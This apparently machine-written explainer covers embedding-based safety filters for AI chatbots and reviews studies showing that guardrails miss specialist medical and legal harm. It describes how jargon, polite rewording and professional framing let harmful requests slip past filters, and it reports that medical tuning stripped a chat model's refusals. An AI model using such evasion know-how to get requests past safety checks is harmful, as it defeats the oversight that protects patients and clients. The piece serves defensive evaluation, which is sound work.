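# Why general-purpose text embeddings miss harmful clinical and legal content, and whether domain training helps

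## How embedding filters screen text for harm

Companies that run chatbots and other AI services usually place a safety filter between the user and the model. The filter checks incoming texts, outgoing texts or both, and blocks those it scores as harmful. An embedding filter is a fast version that takes little computation. It converts a text into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, and uses only those numbers to judge the text. It either compares them with the embeddings of known harmful texts or passes them to a small statistical classifier. The main alternative is a guardrail model, a separate model (often a full language model) that processes the text itself and labels it safe or unsafe.

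Most embedding filters use a general-purpose embedding model, trained on broad collections of text rather than text from a single profession. This may be a weakness for a hospital or a law firm, because some harmful content looks like routine paperwork to anyone outside the field. For example, a layperson would see nothing unusual in an order for low-dose methotrexate "once a day" for arthritis, but a pharmacist would stop it because patients take the drug once a week for that condition and daily doses can kill them. An embedding filter can catch such an order only if the model's embeddings for the daily and weekly versions are different enough.

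### Sentence embeddings and cosine similarity

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that related texts get similar lists. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, write the model as a function θ: S → ℝᵈ, which maps any sentence or paragraph in S to d numbers. Each model has a fixed d, which is 384 for small models in common use, about 1,000 for mid-sized ones, and several thousand for the largest.

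To compute an embedding, the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of numbers for each token in the context of its neighbours, and in many designs averages these lists into one. Most filters then rescale the result to a geometric length of 1. Filters rely on how close embeddings are to each other, because the individual numbers have no meaning that a person could look up. This closeness depends on training. Developers mostly use contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of paired texts together and pushes those of other texts apart.

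The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two embeddings, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d, by the product of their lengths. Each length is the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared entries. A result of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. If both embeddings have length 1, cosine similarity equals the dot product. The scale differs from model to model, so 0.6 may indicate a close match in one model and an ordinary pair of texts in another.

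### Matching against stored harmful texts

The simplest embedding filter keeps a store of texts that people have labelled harmful, along with their embeddings h₁, h₂ and so on. For a new text x it computes the similarity to every stored text, takes the highest value, and compares that with a threshold t:

block x if max cos(x, hᵢ) ≥ t

Suppose a filter uses embeddings of only three numbers and a threshold of 0.6. Its store holds one text, "How do I get opioid tablets without a prescription?", at (0.8, 0.6, 0). A user asks "Where can I buy opioids with no prescription?", which the model places at (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the embeddings have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96, and the filter blocks the question. The model places another text, the order "Arthritis patient: methotrexate 10 mg, once a day", at (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to the stored text is 0.8 ×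 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36, so the filter lets it through. The filter is working as designed, but it misses the dosing error in this order because the store contains nothing like it.

*SHIELD* (2026), a defence against prompts that waste a model's computing time, chose t by running 100 trial prompts and recording the highest similarity of each to its stored attacks. It looked for the threshold with the best overall balance of hits and errors, and for one at which no harmless prompt set off the filter. It settled on 0.6 to avoid flagging harmless prompts, so this stage catches only the clear cases.

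One odd entry in the store can easily distort a result based on the single closest match, so some designs combine several neighbours. *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) uses a small bank of prompts labelled safe or unsafe. According to *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026), the bank holds 50 examples of each kind, and the 13 nearest to the new text count towards its score. Each is weighted in proportion to 1/distance, where distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. kNNGuard computes one such score from sentence embeddings and another from the internal activity of a language model, then combines the two.

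Abdelfattah and colleagues report that moving the filter to a new domain requires only a new bank of examples, which takes under 10 seconds to build. A hospital could use a bank of clinical examples without training anything. But new examples don't change the embedding model. If the model puts the daily methotrexate order and the correct weekly one in almost the same place, storing the daily order in the bank will cause the filter to block both.

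Length is another limit. The sentence encoder in the standard version of kNNGuard, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, discards everything after the first 256 tokens, which is less than a page. This had surprisingly little effect in Ronchetti's tests on general harmful content, because the harmful topic ran through the whole prompt and the opening was about as informative as the middle or the end. But if a single altered clause deep in a contract fell after the cutoff, the filter could not detect it.

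Commercial products use the same idea. Microsoft's *custom categories* feature, part of its Azure content-safety service, combines embedding search with a lightweight classifier to catch new kinds of unwanted content, whereas a blocklist would match only exact text. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares new text with about 40,000 texts, all safe, and flags whatever lies unusually far from them. Its developers therefore don't need to foresee every kind of harm. This approach probably does little to catch the methotrexate order, though, because a collection that covered hospital work would be full of orders that look just like it.

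### A small classifier on a frozen embedding

A classifier-based filter learns a general rule from its examples. Its developers gather harmful and harmless texts, compute an embedding for each, and fit a small statistical model that turns an embedding into a probability of harm. They leave the embedding model itself "frozen", meaning that this training does not change it. The plainest choice of classifier is logistic regression, which gives each position in the embedding a weight and adds a constant b:

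z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any value of z into a probability between 0 and 1. An embedding of 384 numbers requires learning only 385 values.

For the same invented texts, suppose training has produced the weights (5, 1, −1) and b = −2, and the threshold is p = 0.25. The opioid question at (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives z = 3 + 0.8 − 0 − 2 = 1.8, so p = 0.86 and the filter blocks it. The dangerous methotrexate order at (0, 0.6, 0.8) gives z = 0 + 0.6 − 0.8 − 2 = −2.2, so p = 0.10 and it passes. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.05, the filter would block this order, but also every correct order that scores above 0.05, and nearly all hospital orders are correct.

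A filter can also use a classifier other than logistic regression. NVIDIA distributes one that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it takes embeddings from Snowflake's Arctic model as input. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (2024), the research behind the filter, used unmodified embedding models built for search. When the attacks change, the operator retrains only the forest, which takes far less computation than retraining a language model.

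### Measuring a filter

Every measure of a filter's accuracy at a given threshold comes from four counts. The table below shows them for a hypothetical filter that screens 10,000 texts, 360 of them harmful.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 342 (caught) | 18 (missed) |
| Harmless text | 482 (false alarms) | 9,158 (correctly allowed) |

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter catches: 342 / 360 = 95%.
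- A false alarm is a harmless text that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that meet this fate: 482 / 9,640 = 5%.
- Precision is the share of blocked texts that really are harmful: 342 / 824 = 42%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.58.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.
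- nDCG@10 grades search results: it adds up the relevance of the top ten, with less credit for lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible order.

The last of these measures how well a model ranks search results, which is unrelated to blocking. It matters because researchers mostly test embedding models on search. If a query has one relevant document, a model scores 1 for ranking it first and 0.5 for ranking it third.

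The filter's precision in the table is low, despite 95% recall and a false-alarm rate of only 5%, because harmful text is rare. On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter would have 95% precision. Many published tests use balanced sets like this. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) uses a more realistic set, in which 3.6% of 6,998 prompt-response pairs are harmful. A hospital that reads "95% precision" in a paper should check what share of the test set was harmful before expecting the same precision on its own traffic.

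Since the threshold trades misses against false alarms, a fair comparison holds one of them fixed. Some researchers report recall at a 5% false-alarm rate. Ganguly and colleagues instead report the share of safe texts a filter flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, their method flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

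AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold, so it is useful for testing whether an embedding carries the relevant information at all. Ronchetti found that the sentence-embedding half of kNNGuard averaged an AUROC of 0.785 on long prompts with general harmful content. In detecting answers that a source passage does not support, it scored between 0.46 and 0.56, even on texts short enough to avoid truncation at 256 tokens. Those scores are near chance, so no threshold would reliably separate supported from unsupported answers.

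### Reflex-Guard, a current example

In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) built a classifier-based filter typical of current practice. It uses BGE-small-en-v1.5, a general-purpose encoder with 33 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while guardrail models commonly have billions. After light preprocessing, the encoder turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers and rescales it to length 1. A classifier converts the vector into a probability of harm, and the filter blocks any text that scores 0.25 or higher. The team tried seven classifiers, including logistic regression.

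They used 30,568 prompts, 15,568 harmful and 15,000 harmless. They trained on 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection, in which people tried to get bad answers from a chatbot, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. For testing, they took 2,568 harmful prompts from three other collections and set aside another 2,000 harmless ones.

One version of the filter caught 95.9% of harmful prompts and took about 45 milliseconds, while another caught 95.8% and took 37.6 milliseconds. The headline result combines the higher recall with the shorter time, which makes little difference, and compares that time with 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a guardrail model from Meta. A third version, using logistic regression, took 38 milliseconds and caught 94.7% of harmful prompts, with a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The encoder accounts for 35 milliseconds in every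 version. With the overheads of a running system included, these three classifiers averaged between 53 and 70 milliseconds. The Llama Guard 2 figure comes from earlier work on different hardware, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The accuracy figures deserve more caution. Ahmed and colleagues report a precision of 95.2% for the best classifier at the 0.25 threshold, which means that some harmless prompts scored above 0.25. But they also report that none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. The two statements cannot both be true of the same classifier and the same prompts.

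In the same test, a nearest-neighbour rule using the same embeddings caught 86.0% of harmful prompts, well below logistic regression, but raised fewer false alarms. Fonseca and colleagues also found lower recall with nearest neighbours (89%) than with logistic regression (94%) when they screened a language model's answers using the model's own embeddings.

None of the five data sources is a clinical or legal collection. The harmful training prompts concern violence, illegal activities, hate speech, self-harm and sexual content, all of which a layperson can recognise. The harmless prompts include medical and legal questions, so the test gives some evidence about false alarms on these topics, but almost none about missed harm. The harmful and harmless prompts also come from different collections with different subjects and styles, so a classifier can sort many of them correctly just by telling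 the collections apart. That would not help in a hospital, where a dangerous order and the correct one share a subject and a style.

### Why a hospital or law firm might want one

Speed is the most obvious reason to use embedding filters. *Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (Broyde and Joshi, 2026) compared local embedding filters with a cloud language model for screening medical requests. The cloud model took 1,612 milliseconds per check on average, while two general-purpose encoders on a laptop took 16 and 26 milliseconds. An assistant that works in several steps may need a check at each one, so the delays add up.

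An outside service also receives the text it checks. A patient's question may contain a name or a record number that US health-privacy law protects, and a lawyer owes clients a duty of confidentiality. Ahmed and colleagues list healthcare, finance and legal services as fields where sending prompts to an external moderator may break regulations or data policies. An embedding filter is small enough to run on an organization's own computers. NVIDIA's jailbreak filter needs about 527 megabytes of disk space and can run without a graphics processor, according to the company's *Support Matrix*.

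A local filter saves the fee for each outside call, but it may not reduce total cost. Broyde and Joshi point out that it may require larger servers, and they did not measure whether that expense would exceed the savings.

In *CG-Probes*, a project at a Czech cancer centre, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) worked with oncologists to grade patients' questions by medical urgency, which is triage and not quite harm filtering. They calculated the average difference between the embeddings of urgent and non-urgent questions on matching topics, then scored new questions along that direction. The method handled about 30 times as many questions as a guardrail model in the same time. It missed none of 28 real emergencies, while the guardrail model missed 8, but it escalated 19.5% of the harmless questions and the guardrail model escalated none. A hospital can adjust the thresholds if that is too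 many. A cloud-based Google embedding model scored urgency best, though two open models that a hospital could host itself came close.

Broyde and Joshi tested whether a filter of this kind catches harmful clinical requests. They started from 1,800 harmful medical requests in an existing benchmark and had a language model rephrase each one and write a legitimate request about the same condition, at about the same length. Then they trained logistic regression on frozen embeddings. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the filter built on the small MiniLM encoder caught 55.7% of the harmful requests. The one built on BGE-Large, which has ten times as many parameters as Reflex-Guard's encoder, caught 78.7%. A filter built on embeddings from a Google cloud service caught 92.6%, but a hospital must send its text off site to use them.

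The local results are poor compared with the 94.7% that Reflex-Guard's logistic version reached at a similar false-alarm rate. The medical content may not explain the whole drop. Each harmful request was paired with a harmless one on the same condition, which removes easy topic cues and would make any test harder. Clinicians also did not review all the generated requests, so some labels may be wrong. Both local encoders were general-purpose models, and Broyde and Joshi did not try one trained on biomedical text.

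## Harm that only a specialist recognises, and how often safety filters miss it

Domain-specific harm is content that only a reader with knowledge of the field can recognise as dangerous or illegal, such as the daily methotrexate order. A question about how to poison a spouse doesn't qualify, even if it names a prescription drug, because anyone can see that it is harmful. Published tests of "medical" and "legal" harm contain plenty of both kinds, and filters do much better on the obvious kind, so a single score for medical or legal safety can mislead.

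Three test sets from 2025 and 2026 measure how often guardrail models and commercial moderation services miss harm in medicine or law. None of them covers embedding filters, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well such filters work.

### Four kinds of domain-specific harm

Sometimes the harmful meaning of a request lies entirely in a technical term. A request to "upcode" last month's clinic visits is a request for billing fraud, because upcoding means charging for a more expensive service than the patient received. A lawyer who asks for an "ex parte" note to the judge about the merits of a pending case wants to contact the judge without the other side knowing, which conduct rules generally forbid. If the writer replaced either term with its definition, most people would see the problem. Such jargon differs from euphemism, where someone picks an innocent word to hide a plain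 one.

Other content breaks a professional duty in polite language. A psychiatrist might ask for help writing a warm message that invites a current patient to dinner. A lawyer might ask for a friendly letter to the opposing party in a lawsuit, who has their own lawyer, suggesting that they settle directly. Neither request contains a technical term, and both would be harmless from almost anyone else. They are misconduct because professional rules forbid them, and a filter can apply those rules only if its training or stored examples cover them.

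Dual-use knowledge can help people prevent harm or cause it, so the risk depends on who asks. A toxicologist needs to know what kinds of poison a routine post-mortem screen can miss, but a poisoner could use the same information. A divorce lawyer who asks how spouses hide assets may be trying to find hidden assets or to help hide them. Because the wording can be identical, no filter that works from the text alone can separate such cases, however it is trained, although an operator may know who its users are.

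Finally, wrong advice can read as competent, as in the methotrexate order. In law, a well-written memo might give the deadline to sue as three years when the statute allows two, and a client who relies on it loses the claim. In both cases the vocabulary is correct and nobody intends harm. To catch either mistake, a filter would need the correct dose or deadline as well as the topic.

Domain training could plausibly help an embedding model with specialist vocabulary. It is less clear that it would teach the model the legal rules or clinical facts needed to recognise harm, and it cannot provide information about who is asking.

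### Harm carried by technical terms

In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail model and a test around technical vocabulary in finance, medicine and law. Their leading example is a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one deceives anyone who relies on the valuation.

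The team used a program to crawl Wikipedia's finance, healthcare and law categories. It collected about 766,000 page titles and dropped those naming people, organisations or places. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then picked out terms that someone could use in a harmful request, and three human annotators voted on each one. This left 2,646 terms: 989 in finance, 1,012 in healthcare and 645 in law.

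For each term, GPT-4o received the summary of the Wikipedia article and wrote long and short harmful prompts. For the short ones, it was instructed to avoid openly harmful words and rely on technical phrasing. It also wrote harmless prompts from the same kind of material. Three other language models, from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, sorted every prompt into one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless, and a prompt was kept only if at least two chose the same category. With general safety data added, the collection holds 58,928 prompts, many with answers. The test uses 2,275 specialist items: 964 financial, 771 medical and 540 legal.

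The table gives F1 scores on the test prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. WildGuard is a guardrail model from the Allen Institute for AI, and ExpGuard is the team's own seven-billion-parameter model.

| Filter | Financial | Medical | Legal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 6.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 67.5 | 71.1 |
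| WildGuard | 84.8 | 81.0 | 88.0 | 84.4 |
| ExpGuard, trained without specialist data | – | – | – | 85.3 |
| ExpGuard | 94.1 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 93.3 |

F1 makes some of these filters look better than they are. Slightly more than half of the medical and legal prompts in the collection are harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would score about 69. Llama Guard 3 scores no better on these prompts, but it makes the opposite errors, raising few false alarms and missing many harmful prompts.

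Llama Guard 3 missed 39.9% of harmful medical prompts and 46.0% of harmful legal prompts. WildGuard missed 30.0% and 19.5%, respectively, and ExpGuard missed 14.2% and 7.7%.

On general harm WildGuard missed far less, an average of 7.7% across six public test sets. It also flagged prompts more readily on those sets, blocking 17.6% of harmless prompts there and only 3.2% on the specialist test, so the difference in misses isn't clear evidence that specialist content is harder. When Choi and colleagues held false alarms at 5%, WildGuard caught 78.2% of the harmful specialist prompts and an average of 66.7% on the public sets, though one public set, where it caught only 11.4%, drags that average down. Even allowing for that, these results show no sign that WildGuard is worse at separating harmful from harmless prompts when the content is specialist; its usual threshold just suits that content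 badly. Llama Guard 3 does seem to be worse at it, catching 50.6% of the specialist harm and 67.6% of the general harm at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

### Why a moderation service can score almost zero

OpenAI's score of 0.5 in the table may reflect the categories its moderation tool covers rather than a failure to understand technical language. The test data that OpenAI published for its moderation work has eight categories, all of them forms of sexual content, hate, harassment, violence or self-harm. Of the harmful legal prompts in Choi and colleagues' collection, 91% concern fraud or the planning of a crime. A tool with no category for fraud will let a fraudulent request through even if it is written in plain English.

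Results on general harm support this reading. OpenAI's tool scored 79.0 on OpenAI's own data and 9.6 on HarmBench, a public set of general harmful requests. Azure's scores were 80.6 and 5.3. Specialist vocabulary does not explain the low HarmBench scores, because the requests in that set are not specialised.

But missing categories can't explain all of the misses. The three labelling models put 22% of the harmful healthcare prompts under violence or self-harm, which OpenAI's tool does cover. If the test has a similar mix, an F1 of 1.0 out of 100 on medical prompts means the tool missed nearly all of those too. The wording probably contributed to these misses, since GPT-4o was told to leave out openly harmful words in half of its prompt formats.

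The remedy depends on why a hospital's filter misses billing fraud. If the filter has no category for it, the hospital can add one, with some examples. If the filter has the category but fails to connect "upcoding" with it, the examples must include that term, or the underlying model must already place the term near other words for fraud.

### How much the specialist training data explains

When Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without its 19,907 specialist examples, its F1 on the test prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3. This is the best evidence in the three studies that specialist data helps a filter. The retrained model still scored slightly above WildGuard, so the specialist data accounts for roughly eight of the nine points by which ExpGuard beats WildGuard on prompts.

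Specialist training data made little difference when ExpGuard classified answers rather than questions. ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points at judging whether a model's answer was harmful, but removing the specialist data lowered its score by only 0.7 points. Nearly all of that lead must come from something else, such as its larger set of general safety data or its different starting model. Perhaps specialist data adds little here because answers tend to explain in ordinary words what questions express in technical terms.

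It is uncertain how far the eight points would carry over to real traffic, because the same model wrote both the training and test prompts, under the same instructions and from the same kind of encyclopedia summary. ExpGuard may have learned what terms such as "upcoding" mean, or it may have learned how GPT-4o words harmful prompts. Some of the published examples contain verbs that would make even a reader without medical or legal training suspicious. One is a question about how to "exploit" features of a scan to "mislead" healthcare providers, and another is a request for the fastest way to "exploit loopholes" and avoid prosecution.

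The labels are another weak point. Three bank employees, who also co-wrote the paper, checked the financial items and agreed very closely with the language models (Cohen's kappa was 0.89 for prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). They could see the models' label while choosing their own, which tends to raise agreement. Their rule was to mark a prompt unsafe only if it was a request for something illegal, which would not work in medicine, where plenty of dangerous advice is legal.

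No doctor or lawyer checked the medical and legal items. Choi and colleagues argue that the agreement on financial items gives confidence in the others, but this is doubtful for medicine. All three labelling models chose the same category for only about half of medical prompts, compared with 76% of financial prompts and 69% of legal prompts. One published example is a question about how to perform Durkan's test, in which a doctor presses on the wrist to check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the three models labelled it harmful, as "unqualified professional advice", which was enough to make that its final label. Few doctors would probably agree. Some of what the test counts as missed medical harm may therefore be harmless, and a model trained on the same labels will score higher for reproducing the mistakes.

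I still expect part of the gain to be real. ExpGuard's training recipe gave similar results with three different starting models, and a version with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.6, well above the much larger WildGuard. But a set of prompts written and labelled by clinicians would be a much better test of the gain.

### Dangerous questions in clinical language

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, wrote a test called MedHarm that comes at medical harm from the other direction. Where ExpGuard's prompts grew out of vocabulary, MedHarm's grew out of dangerous aims. It has 1,100 queries, 110 in each of ten categories:

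- poisoning that looks like natural disease
- covert poisoning and evading forensic tests
- deliberate overdose
- lethal drug interactions
- drugs for suicide or euthanasia
- illegal organ removal and anaesthesia
- drug abuse and inducing dependency
- chemical and biological weapons in medical terms
- drugs for sexual assault
- harm to pregnant women or fetuses

Language models drafted MedHarm's queries. People with medical backgrounds then removed the implausible ones and rewrote the rest over several rounds, so the queries are probably more medically realistic than ExpGuard's healthcare items. Some queries state the harmful aim directly, and others are framed as fiction or role-play. About 40% are framed as professional work, such as a toxicology report, and these come closest to the dual-use case. For comparison, the team used 1,000 harmless questions from US medical licensing exams.

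They tried four filters on the queries. Granite Guardian is IBM's guardrail model and ShieldGemma is Google's.

| Filter | Harmful queries blocked, as reported | Count given | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 98.6% | 1,085 of 1,100 | 7.4% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 97.5% | 1,063 of 1,100 | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 98.5% | 1,044 of 1,100 | 5.3% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 46.0% | 506 of 1,100 | 0.2% |

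Some of the figures are inconsistent. ShieldGemma's count works out at 94.9% and Granite Guardian's at 96.6%, and an appendix gives different false-alarm rates, including 1.3% for ShieldGemma. These discrepancies don't change the main result that three small guardrail models caught nearly everything, while OpenAI's service caught less than half.

The high scores give limited reassurance about domain-specific harm as defined here, because much of MedHarm covers dangers that laypeople recognise, such as poisoning, suicide, date-rape drugs and nerve agents. The comparison questions also make the task easier. They are exam questions, which usually describe a patient and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment, so a filter could tell them from requests for help with a poisoning by subject and style alone. Even so, the guardrails blocked a notable number of the exam questions.

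OpenAI's 46% partly reflects a filter set to be cautious about blocking, since it stopped only two of the 1,000 harmless questions. But the queries it missed were often ones that chat models answered unsafely. Li and colleagues placed the filter in front of several chat models and measured how many queries still drew an unsafe answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the filter blocked nearly half of all the queries but reduced unsafe answers only from 20.7% to 18.5%. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate stayed at 1.6%. The filter was evidently blocking queries that these two models would have refused anyway. It helped far more with OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model that refuses much less often, reducing unsafe answers from 61.8% to 34.0%.

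A safety filter adds protection only when it blocks a harmful request that the model behind it would have answered. If the filter and the model respond to the same obvious signs of danger, a filter with respectable recall can add almost no protection.

### Medical training and unsafe answers

MedHarm also reports a result about chat models that readers could easily misapply to filters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the queries, while Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a related model tuned on medical material, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%. The share of answers with concrete, usable instructions was 1.5% for the first model and 47.5% for the second. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders about 91% of the time on a sample of 200, so grading error cannot explain a gap this large.

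The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an untuned model in the same family as UltraMedical, has had no training to refuse harmful requests. It gave unsafe answers to 59.7% of the queries, almost exactly the same rate as UltraMedical. This suggests that medical knowledge itself does not make a model dangerous. The simplest explanation is that medical tuning removed the model's tendency to refuse.

This does not always happen. Another medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 4.8%. Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B, whose developers mixed safety examples into its medical training, gave unsafe answers 23.9% of the time, far less often than its base model. The contents of the training data seem to matter more than whether the data is medical.

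An embedding model doesn't answer or refuse requests, so medical training can't make it refuse less often. UltraMedical's 61.2% is therefore no reason to expect that such training would make an embedding filter worse, though it is a good reason for a hospital to test a medical chatbot before using it.

Nearly all the general-purpose and medically tuned models that Li and colleagues singled out did worst on queries about illegal organ removal and anaesthesia. UltraMedical gave unsafe answers to 92.7% of these queries, and even Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed on 11.8%. The team attributes this to the large overlap in wording between harmful requests and ordinary teaching about anaesthesia. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the results, and a filter that treats similarly worded texts as similarly risky would face the same difficulty.

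### Misconduct in polite language

For law, the most detailed evidence comes from *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples in eight fields. The eight fields do not include medicine.

Poly-Guard builds its safety taxonomy from published rules, whereas most taxonomies start from a developer's own list of harms. Its legal part draws on seven documents about the use of AI in legal work. Five come from the American Bar Association and the bars of California, Florida, Texas and Washington, DC, and the other two from the National Center for State Courts and the judiciary of England and Wales. A language model went through each document two pages at a time, turned its warnings into rules beginning "LLMs should not", and grouped the rules into risk categories, 75 across the seven documents. ExpGuard's taxonomy covers legal practice with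 the same 13 categories it uses for everything else, and only one of them, unqualified professional advice, refers to a profession.

The language model wrote five harmful and five harmless requests for each rule. It then reworded the harmful ones to seem well-intentioned and to avoid openly harmful words, though a full answer would still achieve the original aim. Because of this rewording, Poly-Guard is closer to misconduct in polite language than the other two tests are.

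Poly-Guard used a model to extract its rules, with instructions to skip ordinary professional duties, such as billing ethics and competence, and keep only malicious acts, such as forging evidence, leaking privileged documents or coaching a witness to lie. The friendly letter to an opponent who has a lawyer would probably have been left out. Poly-Guard therefore contains serious wrongdoing in polite language, but very little of the everyday misconduct that only a lawyer would notice.

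The 3B version of Granite Guardian had the highest F1 of the guardrails on the legal requests and flagged 74.3% of the harmful ones. WildGuard flagged 63.8%, a filter built on GPT-4o flagged 55.7%, and Amazon's Bedrock guardrail flagged 33.1%. OpenAI's newer moderation service flagged 4.8%, Azure's flagged 0.3%, and OpenAI's older service flagged none.

Many of these filters did better on the part of the test that covers social media and messaging platforms such as Instagram and X. WildGuard caught 85.1% there, and the stricter version of NVIDIA's Aegis guardrail caught 70.6%, compared with 36.2% in law. Some of the difference may come from the polite rewording used in building the legal set, rather than from the legal content itself.

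Three of Meta's Llama Guard models blocked harmless requests more often than harmful ones in 14 of 15 comparisons across the five lawyers' bodies. On requests from the American Bar Association's document, Llama Guard 2 blocked 83.3% of the harmful requests and 89.2% of the harmless ones. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 33.3% of the harmful requests and 59.7% of the harmless ones, and Llama Guard 4 blocked 60.8% and 62.4% respectively.

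This is probably because Kang and colleagues reworded only the harmful requests. A harmless request about preventing forgery can mention forgery openly, while the team removed all such words from its harmful counterpart. A filter that reacts to alarming words will block the harmless request and let the harmful one through. The result is partly an artefact of how the team built the test, but a lawyer who wanted help with something improper would presumably choose polite words too.

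A filter can also miss harmful requests when it sees them together with a model's answers. Granite Guardian had the best F1 of any guardrail on legal requests, but when Kang and colleagues added a model's answers to the American Bar Association requests, its recall fell from 69.9% to 2.7%. WildGuard's recall hardly changed, going from 54.8% to 55.4%.

### How much the result depends on the test

The next table puts together the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught, leaving a dash where nobody tested that version.

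| Filter | Choi and colleagues, medical | Choi and colleagues, legal | Li and colleagues, medical | Kang and colleagues, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma (2B) | – | – | 94.9–98.5% | 0.0% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 23.9% | 6.3% | – | 1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | – | – | 98.6% | 46.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 60.1% | 54.0% | – | 49.2% |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | – | – | 96.6–97.5% | 74.3% |
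| OpenAI omni-moderation | – | – | 46.0% | 4.8% |
| WildGuard | 70.0% | 80.5% | – | 63.8% |

ShieldGemma caught at least 94.9% of the harmful queries in MedHarm but none of the harmful legal requests in Poly-Guard. A larger version missed three quarters of the harmful medical prompts in ExpGuard's test. A vendor could truthfully advertise ShieldGemma as catching 95% of medical harm, but it would do a poor job of detecting billing fraud for a hospital.

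These filters do well on poison and suicide, worse on technical terms, and mostly worse still on polite requests for legal misconduct. This pattern makes sense if the filters detect recognisable danger, but I don't think the table can establish more than that, because the tests differ in field, wording, labelling and settings.

The table leaves out wrong advice that sounds competent because none of the three tests really covers it. ExpGuard has a category for unqualified professional advice, which makes up 27% of its harmful healthcare prompts and 1% of its legal ones, but that category concerns whether someone without training should be getting the advice, not whether the advice is correct. Wrong advice may be the most common kind of harm for a hospital or a law firm, since honest mistakes surely outnumber deliberate attempts to harm someone.

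### What carries over to embedding filters

Reflex-Guard has the same problem of missing categories. It was trained only on harm that a layperson can recognise, so none of its examples would show that a friendly letter to another lawyer's client is misconduct. Adding examples of this misconduct to the training data might fix that, but a better embedding model would not.

Whether the examples would be enough depends on the embeddings, and tests of guardrail models provide little evidence about those. A guardrail model with billions of parameters can relate each word of a prompt to the others before classifying it. A small classifier on an embedding has only a few hundred numbers, which were not designed to detect any particular harm. The embedding might therefore retain the information needed to recognise a harmful prompt that WildGuard misses, or lose it for one that ExpGuard catches.

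Broyde and Joshi's experiment is still the closest thing to a direct test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, WildGuard caught 73.0% of the harmful medical prompts in ExpGuard's test, slightly less than the 78.7% that Broyde and Joshi's BGE-Large classifier caught in their own test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the prompts were different and the BGE-Large classifier had been trained on medical examples. They do suggest that an embedding filter trained on the right examples can be useful on medical content, even with a general-purpose encoder.

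Choi and colleagues also used embeddings to measure how many of their prompts closely resembled those in existing safety datasets, though not to test a filter. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder also used in kNNGuard, only 5.1% of the prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9 to anything in WildGuard's training collection. A filter that stored that collection and required so close a match would catch very little of the new material. The 5.1% is not an estimate of recall, because real filters use looser thresholds, such as SHIELD's 0.6, and the count includes harmless prompts. It does show that a store of general harmful texts contains few near-copies of specialist ones, so a filter must rely on looser resemblance.

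Poly-Guard's reversed verdicts are a more worrying sign. If an embedding mainly reflects a text's subject, it will place a request to prevent forgery close to a request to commit it, and whichever request uses more alarming words may be closer to the stored harmful examples. Nobody has tested this on Poly-Guard's legal requests.

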